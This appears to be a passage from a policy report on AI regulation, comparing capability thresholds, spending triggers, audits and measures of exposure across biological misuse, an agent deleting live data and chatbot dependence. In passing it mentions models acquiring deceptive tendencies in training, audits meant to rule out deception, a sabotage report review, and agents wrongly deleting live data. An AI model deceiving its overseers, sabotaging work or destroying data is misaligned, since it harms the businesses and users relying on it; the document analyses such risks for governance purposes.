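Critics object that features of models become outdated too quickly to base rules on. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A model's abilities also depend increasingly on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses while answering.

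Regulating uses can also cover too much. A Texas proposal, House Bill 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to services and opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. They add that users can do little to detect a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training. These are good objections to making the user responsible for the whole assessment, but they are weaker against asking a bank which accounts its agent can change, because the bank should already know.

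Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, a rule covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The company might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in the models it trains, stores or deploys. It might also have to disclose major decisions that create substantial risk between those regular disclosures. A company couldn't avoid the duty by calling a new system an update, because the rule wouldn't depend on what counts as a new model.

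This structure suits exposure, which often depends on several models, products and internal procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They also point out that an attack on a system with hundreds of millions of users could cause dramatic harm even if the underlying model had no catastrophic abilities.

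But spending is a poor measure of exposure. A spending threshold would cover a company that spends $1.2 billion on research and has no customers, but not one that spends $50 million adapting a free model for 500 million users. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities could spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. Among other measures, they support making essential infrastructure more resilient, which would reduce vulnerability whichever company's model caused the problem.

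They also note that triggers based on a model's dangerous properties would give developers an incentive not to look for those properties. An exposure trigger could create a similar incentive. If a company became subject to new duties at 100 million users, it might stop counting carefully at 90 million, or sell through partners whose users it doesn't count. Requiring every covered company to count its users, whatever the result, would reduce this incentive.

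Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal also focuses on companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many co-authors, so the two proposals shouldn't count as independent support for this approach. The auditing proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the next level soon for the leading companies, and say nobody can yet carry out the top two. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level.

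These audits would examine internal deployments as well as public products, and would combine occasional detailed reviews with continuous monitoring. They could therefore provide good evidence about affordances and reach, but would provide much less about coupling. The proposal doesn't discuss audits of companies that only use other developers' models, though it says high-risk settings need their own assessments. It also leaves out structural risks, such as society becoming more vulnerable to power cuts as it relies more on AI.

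### Three policies applied to three risks

Regulators could rely on model scores alone, require a factual record of exposure as well, or require developers to use exposure in a numerical estimate of risk. The information they would get depends on the danger:

| | Model scores alone | Recorded exposure | Quantified exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Whether the model can help someone make a weapon | Who can use it, whether its weights are public, and whether it can operate laboratory equipment | Likely attackers, their chance of success and deaths per attack |
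| An agent deleting live business data | How often it deletes the wrong data in tests | Whether it can delete live data, who approves this and whether backups work | Expected deletions and losses per year |
| Emotional reliance on a chatbot | How often it encourages dependence in test conversations | The number and ages of its users, and how long they talk to it | How many people become dependent, and how much this harms them |

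Each additional column costs more to produce. Mougan and colleagues explain that EU law requires regulators' measures to be suitable for their purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more costly than their benefits justify. They apply this test to model evaluations, but it would also be sensible for exposure measurement. If a factual record leads to the same decision as a numerical estimate, a regulator has little reason to demand the estimate.

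For biological misuse, model scores matter most, because a model that can't help anyone make a weapon adds little to the risk however many people use it. If a model can help, a record of who has access could justify treating a release to vetted laboratories differently from a public one. The record would need to include how the developer protects the weights, because anyone who stole them could use the model without being approved.

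Numerical estimates are possible but very uncertain. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps an additional 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so most years would have no such deaths and a rare year would have a disaster.

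In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that increase would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, a tenth of GovAI's figure. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they concern different events. But a legal limit of 5,000 expected deaths would permit the model under the estimate based on the expert forecast and forbid it under GovAI's.

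*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to base thresholds on expected harm while accounting for how developers release their models. It could calibrate its risk model for cyberattacks with data on past incidents and tests on simulated networks, but it found too little evidence to support a quantitative threshold for biology. Estimates of biological risk can help governments set priorities but are too uncertain to replace capability thresholds.

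A model test might find that an agent wrongly deletes data in one task out of 100,000. That rate would be the same for a company where the agent can only read the live database and for one where it can erase the only copy. A record of the agent's permissions would show the difference, and it may be enough for the company to act, for example by removing the permission to delete.

If the agent needs that permission, the company can use numbers to decide how much to spend on protection. Suppose the agent performs 2,000 tasks a day, and a deletion costs $50,000 without a tested backup or $2,000 with one. At one deletion in 100,000 tasks, the company should expect 7.3 deletions a year, so the backup would save about $350,000 a year. A backup that costs $30,000 a year would be worth buying even if the true rate were ten times lower, because it would still save about $35,000. The company can therefore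 make a good decision without knowing the rate precisely, and its own records will improve the estimate over time.

Numerical estimates suit this case because the tasks are easy to count and the company bears much of the loss. An average loss would be less useful if one deletion could put the company out of business.

Capability thresholds could completely miss the risk of emotional reliance, because people can depend on a chatbot that lacks advanced scientific skills. Propensity tests are more relevant, but short ones may be misleading because, as the Knight essay notes, long conversations can weaken the effects of safety training. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence among the risks that auditors should examine. They found that company policies and the EU Code of Practice only partly cover social risks of this kind, and that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE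 Act don't cover them.

Reach matters much more for user dependence than for biological misuse. If a chatbot has 500 million users and makes 0.1% of them seriously dependent, it affects 500,000 people. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) recommends a similar calculation that combines how often a harm occurs in a task with how often people do that task in real life.

The 0.1% is hard to estimate because the length of a conversation doesn't show whether it harmed the user. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot for hours because it makes them lonelier, or because they were already lonely and it helps. Counting long conversations would treat both cases as harm. A developer could learn more by randomly offering some adult users reminders to take a break, then comparing their wellbeing several months later with that of similar users who weren't offered them. Until someone has such evidence,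 a regulator can require figures on users' ages and conversation lengths, but a precise total of people harmed would be mostly guesswork.
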